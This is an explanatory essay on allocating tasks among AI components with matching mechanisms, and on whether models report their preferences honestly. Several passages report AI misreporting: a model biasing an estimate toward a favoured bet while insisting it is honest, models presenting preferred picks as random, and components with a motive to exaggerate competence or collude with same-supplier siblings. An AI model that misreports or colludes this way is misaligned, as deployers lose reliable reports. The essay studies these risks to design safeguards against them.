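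The models did badly when the presentation changed. A consistent chooser offered two identical investments would pick each label half the time and score 1. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1, so they nearly always picked the same label. In another test, Buchanan and Foster added a third investment worse than both of the original two, which should not change the odds of choosing one original over the other. If those odds change by a factor of F, the score is 2/(1 + F), so a threefold change scores 0.5. Five models averaged below 0.5, and Gemma 4 averaged 0.122.

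Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable while their strength is not. This gives a deployer a reason to ask for rankings even if components would provide numbers. But the study used investments described by two numbers, which are unusually easy to rank, so the result may not hold for other tasks. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) covers subjects including city populations, jokes and moral dilemmas, and finds that several underlying orderings predict a model's choices better than a single one. At a minimum, the deployer should ask for each ranking twice, with the list of tasks reversed the second time. Where the two answers disagree, the component is probably close to indifferent.

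Preferences can also change with training. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about how people use AI. They repeated Wang and colleagues' forced choice with tasks that would benefit the user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. The original model favoured helping the user over a third party by a score of 1.57. In the copy trained on documents about users exploiting others, the score fell to 0.15. The pattern was less clear in a second model, OLMo. A preference ranking collected from one version of a component may therefore be wrong for the next version.

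### Whether models work less well on disfavoured tasks

A component might do badly at a task it would have avoided, though the evidence for this is weak. If it does, the deployer would lose quality by ignoring preferences, even if satisfying them was never the goal.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences motivate better work. They had seven models make many choices between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or enacting different policies, and fitted a utility scale to each model's answers. The scales predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The researchers promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Judges who couldn't see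 the promise compared entries written for high-ranked outcomes with entries written for low-ranked ones.

| What the judges compared | Share of wins for the first version | Clear effects in the expected direction (out of 28 model-task pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured outcome against disfavoured outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Strong appeal for effort against none | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

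The models could evidently write better when a prompt asked them to, and the judges could detect the improvement. Promising a favoured outcome made no measurable difference, but entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against entries with no cause attached. For grant abstracts, the figure was 29.9 percent.

This experiment varied the consequences of a task but not the task, so it doesn't show how well a model sorts words when it would rather explain a concept. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found, by Zhou and Ackerman's account, that preferences predicted donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. However, Betley and colleagues report an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. So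 a deployer has good reason to expect worse work on harmful tasks, but little reason so far to expect it on merely dull ones.

### From choosing a task to misreporting for it

The task preferences that *AI Revealed Preferences* found in models would lead a component to lie about its ranking only if several other conditions held. The preference would have to carry over from direct choices to reports. The component would have to see that its report affects the allocation and work out which false report would help. It would then have to give that report even though the deployer asked for an honest one. Wang and colleagues tested none of these conditions, because a model in their experiments got the task it wanted by naming it.

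The first step looks doubtful. Zhou and Ackerman found preferences that predicted choices very well but did not predict effort at all. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), preferences fitted to models' answers to direct questions mispredicted how the same models played the final round of economic games, when there were no later moves to plan for. The error was most consistent for the player's own monetary payoff, which matters most in a model of self-interested misreporting.

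But a report can be biased without any plan to gain by it. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Most models' estimates moved towards that side. In one case, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while insisting that it was giving its honest answer. In another test, the models had to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they favoured, and mostly presented the picks as random. The researchers note that many of the biases are small and that some of the tasks are artificial.

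These results are hard to sort into mistakes and strategic misreports. The estimates changed with the payoff, as strategic reports would, but the model's written reasoning often showed no intention to mislead. If a component's preferences influence its ranking, that is fine when the deployer asked for a preference ranking. In a competence ranking, that influence moves favoured tasks up the list whether or not the component is good at them. Changing the allocation rule to remove the incentive to lie may not help much, because the component wasn't calculating what it would gain by lying. The deployer would need to check the ranking against results, and it should also run any lotteries itself.

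### When components want the same tasks

Shared preferences cause a different problem, even if every report is honest. Suppose Z's utilities for A, B and C were 5, 4 and 3 instead of 3, 7 and 2. All three components would then report the ranking A, B, C. The six possible allocations have totals ranging from 8 to 17, and all six are Pareto efficient, because one component can get a task it ranks higher only if another gets one it ranks lower. The deployer can learn from the rankings that A is popular, but not which component should get it. Choosing one of the six allocations at random gives an average total of 12, compared with 17 for the best.

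How closely real models' rankings agree depends on the tasks. Wang and colleagues compared every pair of their 20 models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The median was 0.79 for categories of question and 0.63 for single questions. For the professional tasks in GDPval, it was 0.53 for sectors and 0.46 for single tasks, with some pairs of models near zero. In the original example, X and Z disagree only about the order of A and B, which gives a correlation of 0.5. Rankings of professional tasks therefore seem to differ about as much as X's and Z's did, while rankings of broad categories of question are much closer to identical.

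The components in a deployer's pool may agree more than these medians suggest. On GDPval, models tended to agree with others of similar strength, and a deployer will often pick components of similar strength. If suppliers compete for winrate, their models' abilities may also converge, making their competence rankings more alike. The deployer then needs another way to decide which component gets A, because asking the components which of them is best at it would again give them a reason to exaggerate their abilities.

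## Rules under which an honest ranking is safe

One way to settle who gets task A is to let the components choose in turn. Under serial dictatorship, the deployer puts the components in an order, and each takes its favourite of the tasks still left. The components can also submit rankings beforehand and leave the choosing to the deployer, who then works through three steps:

1. Fix an order of the components without looking at their rankings.
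2. Give the first component the task at the top of its ranking.
3. Give each later component, in order, the task it ranks highest among those left.

Sönmez and Ünver (2011) state in *Matching, Allocation, and Exchange of Discrete Resources* that this rule is strategyproof and Pareto efficient. Each property takes a few lines to prove.

The rule is strategyproof because the components ahead of component i determine which tasks are left at i's turn, and i's report cannot affect their choices. Component i then receives the remaining task that its report ranks highest, so an honest report gets it the best task available, and a false report gets it the same task or a worse one.

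To check Pareto efficiency, suppose another allocation leaves no component worse off. The first component already has its favourite task, so it must keep that task in the other allocation. The second has its favourite of the remaining tasks, so it must keep its task too, and so on down the order. Every component therefore keeps its task, so the two allocations are the same.

Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez proved the converse in 1998, that every Pareto-efficient allocation is the result of serial dictatorship under some order. In an efficient allocation, at least one component must have its favourite task. If none did, one could go from any component to the holder of its favourite, then to the holder of that component's favourite, and so on. With finitely many components, this path would eventually form a loop, and every component on the loop would gain if each received its favourite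 from the next. A component that has its favourite can therefore go first in the order, and repeating the argument without that component and its task gives the rest of the order. A deployer who adopts serial dictatorship rules out no efficient allocation, but can't tell from the rankings which order leads to the best one.

### Drawing the order by lottery

For the three components of the running example, the six possible orders give these results:

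| Order | X gets | Y gets | Z gets | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | A | B | C | 10 |
| X, Z, Y | A | C | B | 14 |
| Y, X, Z | B | A | C | 16 |
| Y, Z, X | C | A | B | 17 |
| Z, X, Y | A | C | B | 14 |
| Z, Y, X | C | A | B | 17 |

A deployer with no reason to favour any component can draw the order by lottery, which makes the rule random serial dictatorship (RSD). Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (2003), in *School Choice*, report that colleges almost always assign dormitory rooms this way. If all six orders are equally likely, the average total is (10 + 14 + 16 + 17 + 14 + 17)/6 = 14.67, and the best possible total is 17. Assigning tasks at random without rankings would average 12, so using the rankings closes a little over half of the gap between 12 and 17.

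The rest is lost because X and Y submit the same ranking, so each has a 1/2 chance of getting A, 1/6 of B and 1/3 of C. RSD can't favour Y for A, although Y gains far more from A than X does. The loss can be much larger with more components and more lopsided utilities.

Whatever order the lottery draws, a component does at least as well by ranking honestly as by lying, so it also does at least as well on average. Chakrabarty and Swamy classify RSD as "strongly truthful", which means that for any number k, an honest ranking maximizes a component's chance of getting one of its top k tasks. This holds however the component's utilities are spaced, so it can tell that honesty is best without knowing those utilities.

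X might still be tempted to play safe. It likes B almost as much as A, and A is popular, so it could rank B first in the hope of avoiding C. With the other two honest, the chances are:

| X's report | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | X's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (honest) | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 4.17 |
| B, A, C | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 3.83 |

Ranking B first only exchanges chances of A for chances of B. X is just as likely to end up with C.

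The deployer doesn't have to fix the whole order in advance. In a *sequential* dictatorship, as *Breaking Ties among Equals* (2024) defines it, who chooses next can depend on what earlier components received. For instance, Y could choose first, then Z if Y takes A, or X if it doesn't. Honesty remains safe because a component's report can affect only who chooses after it. With two components this makes no difference, since only one is left to go second.

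### Different priorities for different tasks

A single order suits a deployer who has no view about which component should do which task, but one who has tested the components may want Z first in line for one task and X for another. School districts have the same problem, as Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez explain, because a child may have priority at one school for having a sibling there and at another for living within walking distance. Here, a priority is the deployer's order of components for a given task.

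Suppose that on the basis of its tests, the deployer sets these priorities:

| Task | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Z | X | Y |
| B | X | Y | Z |

The priorities for C won't matter. Z is first in line for A but would rather do B, while X is first in line for B but would rather do A. An obvious idea is to let them swap.

Top trading cycles is a rule that finds such swaps. It comes from a 1974 paper by Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf, who credited the procedure to David Gale. The deployer proceeds as follows:

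1. Draw an arrow from each component to its favourite remaining task, and from each remaining task to the remaining component with the highest priority for it.
2. Find a closed loop of arrows. There is always at least one, because every component and task has an arrow leading out of it and there are only finitely many of them.
3. Give each component on the loop the task its arrow points to, and remove those components and tasks.
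4. Repeat until no components are left.

In the example, the arrows from X and Y go to A, and the arrow from Z goes to B. The arrow from A goes to Z, and the arrow from B goes to X. This gives the loop X → A → Z → B → X, so X gets A and Z gets B. Y is left with C. The total is 6 + 7 + 1 = 14.

Much as before, the result is Pareto efficient because the components on the first loop get their favourite tasks, those on the next loop get their favourites among the remaining tasks, and so on. If every task had the same priority order, the top remaining component's favourite task would always point back to it, and the rule would reduce to serial dictatorship.

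A component loses nothing by honestly pointing to its favourite task first, because any task it could have now will still be there later. Suppose component Z could have task A immediately by pointing to it, but prefers task B. Z can safely point to B because A's arrow leads to Z, so A can't leave before Z does. This also holds if the arrow leads to Z through several other components, since none of them can leave before Z either. Lying can't save a task that leaves in a loop without Z, because such loops don't depend on Z's report.

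By the same argument, a component never ends up with a task it likes less than one for which it has top priority. This guarantee matters when the deployer wants to reassign tasks that components already hold. If the deployer gives each component top priority for its current task, no component will be worse off after the trades. According to Sönmez and Ünver, Ma proved in 1994 that when each component starts with one task, no other rule combines this guarantee with strategyproofness and Pareto efficiency.

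### Deferred acceptance

The swap ignores one claim. Y ends up with C but would rather do B, and it has higher priority for B than Z, which got it. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez call this "justified envy". A deployer who wants to rule it out can use deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Versions of it assign medical graduates to American hospitals and students to universities in Hong Kong. Applied to components and tasks, it has four steps:

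1. Each component applies for the task at the top of its ranking.
2. For each task, the deployer provisionally accepts the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the others.
3. Each component that has just met with a rejection applies for the next task in its ranking. The deployer compares it with the task's current holder, if there is one, keeps whichever has the higher priority and rejects the other.
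4. When there are no more rejections, the provisional assignments become final.

No component applies for the same task twice, so the process must end. With the same rankings and priorities as before, it runs like this:

| Round | Applications | Holder of A | Holder of B | Holder of C | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X and Y for A, Z for B | X | Z | none | Y |
| 2 | Y for B | X | Y | none | Z |
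| 3 | Z for A | Z | Y | none | X |
| 4 | X for B | Z | X | none | Y |
| 5 | Y for C | Z | X | Y | none |

Z gets A, X gets B and Y gets C, for a total of 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. X and Z both prefer the tasks they got by trading, and Y gets C under either rule. Y's application for B set off a chain of rejections that reduced the other two components' combined total by five points without benefiting Y.

The deployer never passes over a component for a task in favour of one with lower priority. If a component prefers another task to the one it got, it must have applied for that task and been rejected. The task then had a holder with higher priority, and the deployer replaces a holder only with one of still higher priority, so the final holder also outranks the rejected component.

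Of the six possible allocations, only this one passes the test:

| Allocation | Total | Passed over for a task despite higher priority |
|---|---|---|
| Y on A, Z on B, X on C | 17 | X for A and B |
| Y on A, X on B, Z on C | 16 | X and Z for A |
| X on A, Z on B, Y on C | 14 | Y for B |
| X on A, Y on B, Z on C | 10 | Z for A |
| Z on A, X on B, Y on C | 9 | none |
| Z on A, Y on B, X on C | 6 | X for B |

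Gale and Shapley proved in their original paper that when several allocations pass, deferred acceptance finds the one that every component likes at least as much as any of the others. Therefore, no procedure that strictly respects these priorities could avoid the loss of five points.

A small change to the priorities could remove the conflict between deferred acceptance and Pareto efficiency. On task A, Z comes before X and X before Y, but on task B, Y comes before Z. Haluk Ergin showed in 2002 that cycles of this kind cause the conflict. If the deployer moved Z above Y on task B, it would reject Y's application for B in round 2. Y would then go straight to C, leaving X with A and Z with B, as under trading. A deployer should therefore rank Y above Z only if there is a real difference between them. If its tests can't separate two components, it will have to break the tie by lottery, and Abdulkadiroğlu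 and Sönmez suggest using one lottery for all tasks. Separate lotteries can create cycles by chance and so lower the components' utility.

### Choosing between the two rules

The better rule depends on what the priorities mean. Turkish law requires university admissions to follow exam scores strictly, so Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez consider deferred acceptance the right choice there. In Columbus, Ohio, pupils had guaranteed places at some local schools, and a lottery settled most other priorities. The two researchers think trading could suit Columbus better, because it would protect the guaranteed places and override only priorities set by lottery.

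The totals of 14 and 9 measure how much the components value their own tasks, not how well they do them. If the priorities are based on measured performance, deferred acceptance has given A and B to the components that do them best, while trading has given B to Z, the worst of the three at it. A deployer who cares only about output may well prefer deferred acceptance, despite its total of 9. But if the priorities only reflect, for example, which component the deployer installed first, there is little reason to give up five points to respect them.

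Neither rule maximises measured performance. The priorities are also rankings, so they don't show whether Z is slightly better or ten times better than X at task A.

### Why honesty is safe under deferred acceptance

Deferred acceptance is strategyproof for the components, as Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved in 1981. The main reason is that acceptances are provisional. If the deployer made them final in each round, a component that applied for a popular task and was rejected might find its second choice already taken. Under deferred acceptance, it can still displace the holder of its second choice if it has higher priority for that task, so applying for the popular task first does not hurt its chances of getting the second.

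Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, use the word "menu" for the set of tasks a component can get by varying its own report. In the example, with the other two components honest, the menus are:

| Component | Menu under trading | Menu under deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| X | A, B, C | B, C |
| Y | C | C |
| Z | A, B, C | A, C |

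Under deferred acceptance, X can't get A with any report, and Z can't get B. Y can get only C under either rule, so it can't gain by lying.

Gonczarowski and colleagues propose explaining a rule to its participants in these terms: the others' reports determine your menu, and then you get the option on it that you ranked highest. They describe both trading and deferred acceptance this way. For trading, their description also yields a proof that the usual procedure is strategyproof. They show that no such proof is available for deferred acceptance, which fits with how hard it is to see why honesty is safe there.

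### Rules that are obviously safe

A rule may be strategyproof without the participants realising it. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a stricter standard. Consider the first point at which an honest participant and a liar would act differently. A rule is obviously strategyproof if, at every such point, the worst result that could follow from honesty is at least as good as the best result that could follow from lying:

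min uᵢ(honest) ≥ max uᵢ(lie),

where the minimum and the maximum run over everything the other participants, and any lottery, might do. Ordinary strategyproofness makes the comparison separately for each thing the others might do. A participant has to reason case by case to see that an ordinary strategyproof rule is safe, but to see that an obviously strategyproof one is safe, it only needs to know what each action could lead to.

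Serial dictatorship passes or fails this test depending on how the deployer runs it. Take the order X, Y, Z, and suppose the components submit lists in advance. Y doesn't know what X will take and is considering a false list that puts B first:

| X takes | Y's result with the honest list A, B, C | Y's result with the false list B, A, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | B (worth 2) | B (worth 2) |
| B | A (worth 9) | A (worth 9) |
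| C | A (worth 9) | B (worth 2) |

In every row, honesty does at least as well as lying, so the rule is strategyproof. But it isn't *obviously* strategyproof, because the best result of lying is 9 and the worst result of honesty is 2. If the components choose in turn, Y acts after X has taken A. Y then sees that B and C are left and is certain to get 2 from B or 1 from C, so it only has to compare those two results.

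The same is true of RSD when the components choose in turn after the draw. Each component moves once and picks from a set that is already fixed, as *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority* explains. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) reports a stronger result by Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan that, under their conditions, RSD is the only rule that is efficient, treats all agents alike and is obviously strategyproof.

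Li tested the difference on students at Ohio State University. Groups of four divided four cash prizes worth at most $1.25 each. Every player knew what each prize was worth, so the correct ranking was plain. Mistakes changed the outcome of 36 percent of games when players submitted lists, compared with 7 percent when they picked in turn. Practice may have helped a little, since the rate with lists fell from 43 percent over the first five rounds to 29 percent over the next five, but that was still over four times the rate for picking in turn. The most common mistake was to swap the two best prizes, as in Y's false list. Some of the mistakes could have been carelessness because the stakes were so small, but they were just as small when players picked in turn.

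These were people. A program that searches all possible cases would not need the help, but language models might. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found that models also misreport under deferred acceptance. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that trading doesn't always elicit more honesty than a rule that isn't strategyproof.

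Choosing in turn also lets components of any ability check whether the deployer keeps its promise. A component that submits a list can't see the other lists, so it can't tell whether a deployer that promised serial dictatorship instead gave the best task to a component it favours. When components choose in turn, the deployer promises each one its choice of the tasks on offer, and the component can see whether it gets the task it picks. Li proves more generally that a planner using obviously strategyproof rules can achieve exactly the results it could achieve if it could commit only to promises whose breach the affected agent could detect. Choosing in turn is slower, though, because each component has to wait for the ones before it.

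Top trading cycles generally fails Li's test. Suppose three components, X, Y and Z, each hold the task they like least, and the deployer first asks X which of the other two tasks it wants. X honestly asks for Y's. If Y and Z want each other's tasks, X keeps its own. If X instead falsely asks for Z's task and Z wants X's, X gets Z's task, which it prefers to its own. X's worst result from honesty is therefore worse than its best result from lying, and the same holds for whichever component the deployer asks first. Li shows that with three or more components that each own a task, no way of running the procedure avoids this.

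Troyan found that the rule can pass if the arrows from the tasks never lead to more than two components at a time, an exception that *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* also reports. The running example qualifies if X also has top priority for C. The deployer first asks X whether to take B or C now, or wait for A. Waiting is obviously safe, because even if Z takes A, X can still have B. Z then chooses from all three tasks and takes B, so X gets A and Y gets C.

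Deferred acceptance has a similar limit. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, prove that in general no obviously strategyproof procedure can rule out justified envy. One does exist if the priorities contain no cycles. The deployer asks components questions such as "Is this your favourite of all the tasks still left?" and assigns the task at once if the answer is yes. In large markets with random priorities, such a procedure almost certainly doesn't exist. *Classification of Priorities Such That Deferred Acceptance is Obviously Strategyproof* (2020) identifies exactly which priorities allow one. A deployer with many components and varied test results will therefore usually have to choose between an obviously strategyproof procedure and strict respect for its priorities.

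### When the guarantees fail

All these guarantees depend on conditions that a deployer can easily break without noticing. One condition is that a component's priorities must not depend on its own report. If the deployer orders the queue by the components' stated confidence, each has a reason to claim 100 percent to get an earlier turn. A component also has a reason to misreport its ranking if ranking a task first moves it to the front of the queue for that task. Priorities based on the deployer's own tests are safe, as long as a component can't gain by doing badly on them.

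The proofs also assume that each component gets exactly one task. If components pick in turn over more than one round, a component may do better by taking a popular task first and leaving its favourite for later if no other component wants it.

A further assumption is that a component cares only about its own task. In Chakrabarty and Swamy's model of matching, for example, an agent is indifferent between any two allocations that give it the same item. This assumption can fail when one supplier provides several components. Suppose X and Y come from the same supplier, which has trained X to value Y's results as much as its own. Under serial dictatorship with the order X, Y, Z, an honest X takes A and leaves B for Y, for a combined value of 6 + 2 = 8. If X ranks B first instead, X gets B and Y gets A, for a combined value of 5 + 9 = 14, so X has a reason to misreport which task it would rather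 do.

In this case the lie also helps the deployer, since it raises the total from 10 to 16. But X can no longer rely on any one ranking, because it would have done better to take A if Y had asked for C. X has to guess what Y will report, which a strategyproof rule should make unnecessary. Li proves that under an obviously strategyproof rule, no group can misreport so that every member gains. That doesn't prevent this lie, because X gives up a point on its own task so that Y can gain seven.

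Rules can be designed for agents who care about one another's results, but they have drawbacks. *Keeping Your Friends Close* (Elkind and Tsang, 2020) studies buyers of land who want to live next to their friends. It proposes variants of RSD under which buyers can honestly report both how much they value each plot and who their friends are. These rules come reasonably close to the best possible total if friendship is worth a lot to the buyers. If it is worth little, the rules have to restrict the buyers' choices considerably and can guarantee only a poor total.

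Finally, the guarantees apply only to preference rankings. Serial dictatorship, trading and deferred acceptance make it safe for a component to report which task it wants, but they give it no reason to reveal which task it does well. If the deployer asks for a competence ranking and then treats it as a list of choices, a component that is best at C but would rather do A gains by putting A first, because the rule gives priority to the task at the top of its list.

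## Efficient rules that reward some misreports

Under random serial dictatorship (RSD), a component never gains by misreporting its ranking, but the allocation can be inefficient. If the components rank honestly, other rules can give more of them their first choice or improve every component's chances at once. However, these rules sometimes give a component a reason to misreport.

### Settling first choices first

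Immediate acceptance works like deferred acceptance, except that every acceptance is final. In round 1, each component applies for its first choice, and the deployer gives each task to the applicant with the highest priority. In round 2, the components without a task apply for their second choices, which they can get only if those tasks are still free, and so on down the rankings. The rule is also called the Boston mechanism because, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), Boston was probably the first school district to adopt it.

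Suppose X, Y and Z have their usual utilities and the priority order for every task is Y, X, Z. X can report honestly or put B first:

| X's report | X gets | Y gets | Z gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (honest) | C (worth 1) | A (worth 9) | B (worth 7) | 17 |
| B, A, C | B (worth 5) | A (worth 9) | C (worth 2) | 16 |

If X ranks the tasks honestly, it loses A to Y in round 1, while Z takes B. X has higher priority than Z for B but applies one round too late. If X puts B first, it beats Z and gains four points. Under deferred acceptance, X could rank honestly and still get B.

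*Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) describes how parents similarly rank schools strategically. One strategy is to put an undersubscribed school they like first. Another is to keep the popular favourite first and put a less popular school second as a safe choice. Both strategies require parents to guess what other families will do.

Immediate acceptance is Pareto efficient if every component reports its true ranking. When a component gets its task in round 3, its first two choices have already gone to others, so it has its favourite of the tasks that were left. The rest of the proof is the same as for serial dictatorship. The rule also gives as many components as possible their first choice.

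The average benefit is modest, however. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Immediate and Deferred Acceptance* (Ortega, 2026) compares the two rules when n students rank n schools at random and report honestly. A student who gets her r-th choice has made r applications, so the average rank is the total number of applications divided by n. Deferred acceptance ends once every school has received an application. This resembles collecting n different coupons from cereal boxes, which takes about n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) boxes on average. The average rank is therefore roughly ln n. Ortega proves that immediate acceptance needs about the same number of applications, so the ratio between the two average ranks approaches 1 as n grows, though slowly. In simulations with 10,000 students, the average rank was 8.44 under immediate acceptance and 9.74 under deferred acceptance.

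Strategic reports can wipe out this advantage. *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism* (2025) considers 1,000 students and 1,000 schools. With honest reports, the average student gets about her 7th choice. In at least one Nash equilibrium, where no student would gain by changing only her own report, she gets her 145th. This is a bad case rather than a forecast, because it assumes that students know one another's preferences.

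### A misreport that helps everyone

When components don't know one another's utilities, misreports under immediate acceptance can be useful because they convey how strongly a component prefers a task, which a ranking leaves out. Suppose X competes with two components that both have Y's utilities of 9 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and the deployer breaks ties by lottery. All three components prefer A to B and B to C. If they all report honestly, each has a one-third chance of getting each task, which gives each an expected utility of 4.

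If X ranks B first instead, it gets B for certain, which is worth 5. The other two draw lots for A, and the loser takes C, so each has an expected utility of (9 + 1)/2 = 5. All three gain, and the total rises from 12 to 15. Under RSD, all three would rank honestly, and each would have an expected utility of 4.

Ortega cites several theoretical studies in which immediate acceptance beats deferred acceptance in this way, and several empirical studies that suggest school districts would lower students' welfare by switching to deferred acceptance. But X gains only because it guesses correctly that nobody else will put B first. If Z from the original example replaced one of the other two, X would face a draw for B and expect (5 + 1)/2 = 3, less than the 3.5 it would get by ranking honestly.

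### Dividing chances instead of tasks

RSD always produces a Pareto-efficient allocation once the deployer has drawn the order. Before the draw, though, there may be another lottery that every component prefers. *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001) gives the standard example. Components 1 and 2 rank four tasks a, b, c, d, and components 3 and 4 rank them b, a, d, c. If components 1 and 2 draw the first two turns, the second to choose gets b. If components 3 and 4 draw them, the second to choose gets a. Component 1 therefore has some chance of getting b and component 3 some chance of getting a, and both would gain by exchanging those chances.

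The rule that Bogomolnaia and Moulin propose, the probabilistic serial rule, avoids this waste. It treats each task as a loaf of probability that the components eat:

1. At time 0, every component starts eating its favourite task, at a speed of one whole task per unit of time.
2. When a task runs out, the components that were eating it move on to their favourite among the tasks that still have some left.
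3. At time 1, everyone stops. The share of a task that a component has eaten is its chance of receiving that task.

Here, components 1 and 2 finish a at time 1/2, and components 3 and 4 finish b at the same time. Components 1 and 2 then share c, and components 3 and 4 share d.

| Components and rule | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 under RSD | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| 1 and 2 under probabilistic serial | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
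| 3 and 4 under RSD | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| 3 and 4 under probabilistic serial | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Switching from RSD to the probabilistic serial rule gives component 1 an expected gain of

[u₁(a) − u₁(b) + u₁(c) − u₁(d)]/12,

which is positive for any utilities that fit its ranking. The same holds for the other three, so the deployer can be sure that every component prefers the new lottery without knowing any utilities.

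One lottery dominates another for a component if it gives the component at least as high a chance of getting one of its top k tasks for every k, and a higher chance for some k. Bogomolnaia and Moulin call a random allocation ordinally efficient if no other random allocation gives some components a dominating lottery and the rest the same lottery. When reports are honest, the probabilistic serial rule is always ordinally efficient, but RSD sometimes isn't. Ordinal efficiency is stricter than Pareto efficiency after the draw but looser than efficiency judged by the actual utilities, which rankings don't determine.

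Unlike RSD, the rule is also envy-free. A component eats only its top k tasks until they have all run out, so no other component can eat more of those k tasks in total. This holds for every k, so a component never prefers another's lottery to its own, whatever its utilities.

The deployer still has to turn the shares into whole tasks. In the example, one coin flip is enough. Heads gives tasks a, c, b and d to components 1, 2, 3 and 4, and tails gives them c, a, d and b. A theorem of Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann guarantees that a suitable lottery exists whenever there are as many tasks as components. But the lottery can be complicated, and Che and Kojima (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms*, consider this a drawback of the rule because participants can follow an RSD draw much more easily.

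In the X-Y-Z example, switching from RSD would gain nothing. X and Y each eat half of A, all three share what is left of B, and their chances are the same as under RSD.

### A profitable lie under the probabilistic serial rule

Suppose component 1 ranks three tasks a, b, c, with utilities of 10, 9 and 0. Component 2 ranks them b, a, c, and component 3 ranks them b, c, a. If all three report their true rankings, component 1 eats a alone until time 1/2, when the others finish b. Component 2 then joins component 1, and they finish a at time 3/4. All three then eat c until time 1.

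If component 1 puts b first, all three eat b and finish it at time 1/3. Components 1 and 2 then share a until time 5/6, which leaves them only a sixth of the time for c.

| Component 1's report | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (honest) | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 7.5 |
| b, a, c | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 8 |

The lie works because component 1 can get some of b before the others finish it, and most of a is still left afterward. Component 1 gives up a 1/4 chance of a for a 1/3 chance of b, which helps only if b is worth more than 7.5 to it. The rule still guarantees that no lie can get a component a lottery that dominates the one it would get by reporting honestly, a property that *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility* (2020) calls weak strategyproofness. So a component has to know more than its own ranking to tell whether lying helps.

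The lie also makes the allocation inefficient, even though efficiency was the reason for using the rule. Component 1 now has a 1/3 chance of b, although it prefers a, and component 2 has a 1/2 chance of a, although it prefers b. Both would gain if component 1 traded its 1/3 chance of b for a 1/3 chance of a from component 2. Component 3 loses without compensation, because its chance of b, its favourite, falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

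Under RSD, component 1 could have ranked honestly and had an expected utility of 8.33, because it gets task a unless the order is 3, 2, 1. Component 2 has a better lottery under the probabilistic serial rule. So the rule does not always improve on RSD for every component, although it does in the four-component case.

### What no rule can combine

A better-designed rule can't remove this conflict entirely. Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that with at least four components and four tasks, no rule based on rankings has all of these properties:

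- It is strategyproof.
- It gives components that report the same ranking the same lottery.
- It is ordinally efficient.

With three components, RSD has all three properties. *Fairness and Efficiency* (2014) adds that in this case RSD is the only strategyproof rule under which no component strictly envies another with the same ranking and the result after the draw is always Pareto-efficient. With four or more components, relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much. *On Probabilistic Assignment Rules* (2025) notes that Youngsub Chun and Kiyong Yun proved the impossibility in 2020 with a weaker form of strategyproofness.

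The theorem means that a deployer must give up at least one of three properties, whichever rule it chooses. RSD is not ordinally efficient, the probabilistic serial rule is not strategyproof, and serial dictatorship in a fixed order does not guarantee equal treatment. School districts can hardly give up equal treatment, but a deployer may not owe its components any fairness. It might still want a lottery, because a fixed order could turn out badly every time.

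Heo and colleagues report a 2022 result by Harless and Phan that the deployer can shuffle three neighbours in the queue by lottery and keep everyone else's place fixed without losing ordinal efficiency. Heo and colleagues show that the deployer can shuffle only two if the lottery has to be efficient for every set of utilities that fits the rankings.

Equal treatment can also leave a component with far less utility than it could have had. Suppose n components all submit the same ranking, so each gets every task with probability 1/n. Component 1 values its second choice almost as much as its first and the rest very little, while the others care about almost nothing but their first. On a scale from 0 for the worst task to 1 for the best, component 1's expected utility is about 2/n. If it traded its chance of the first task for the others' chances of the second, its expected utility would rise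 to nearly 1, from about 0.2 with ten components, and no one would be worse off. The deployer can't arrange this trade from the rankings alone.

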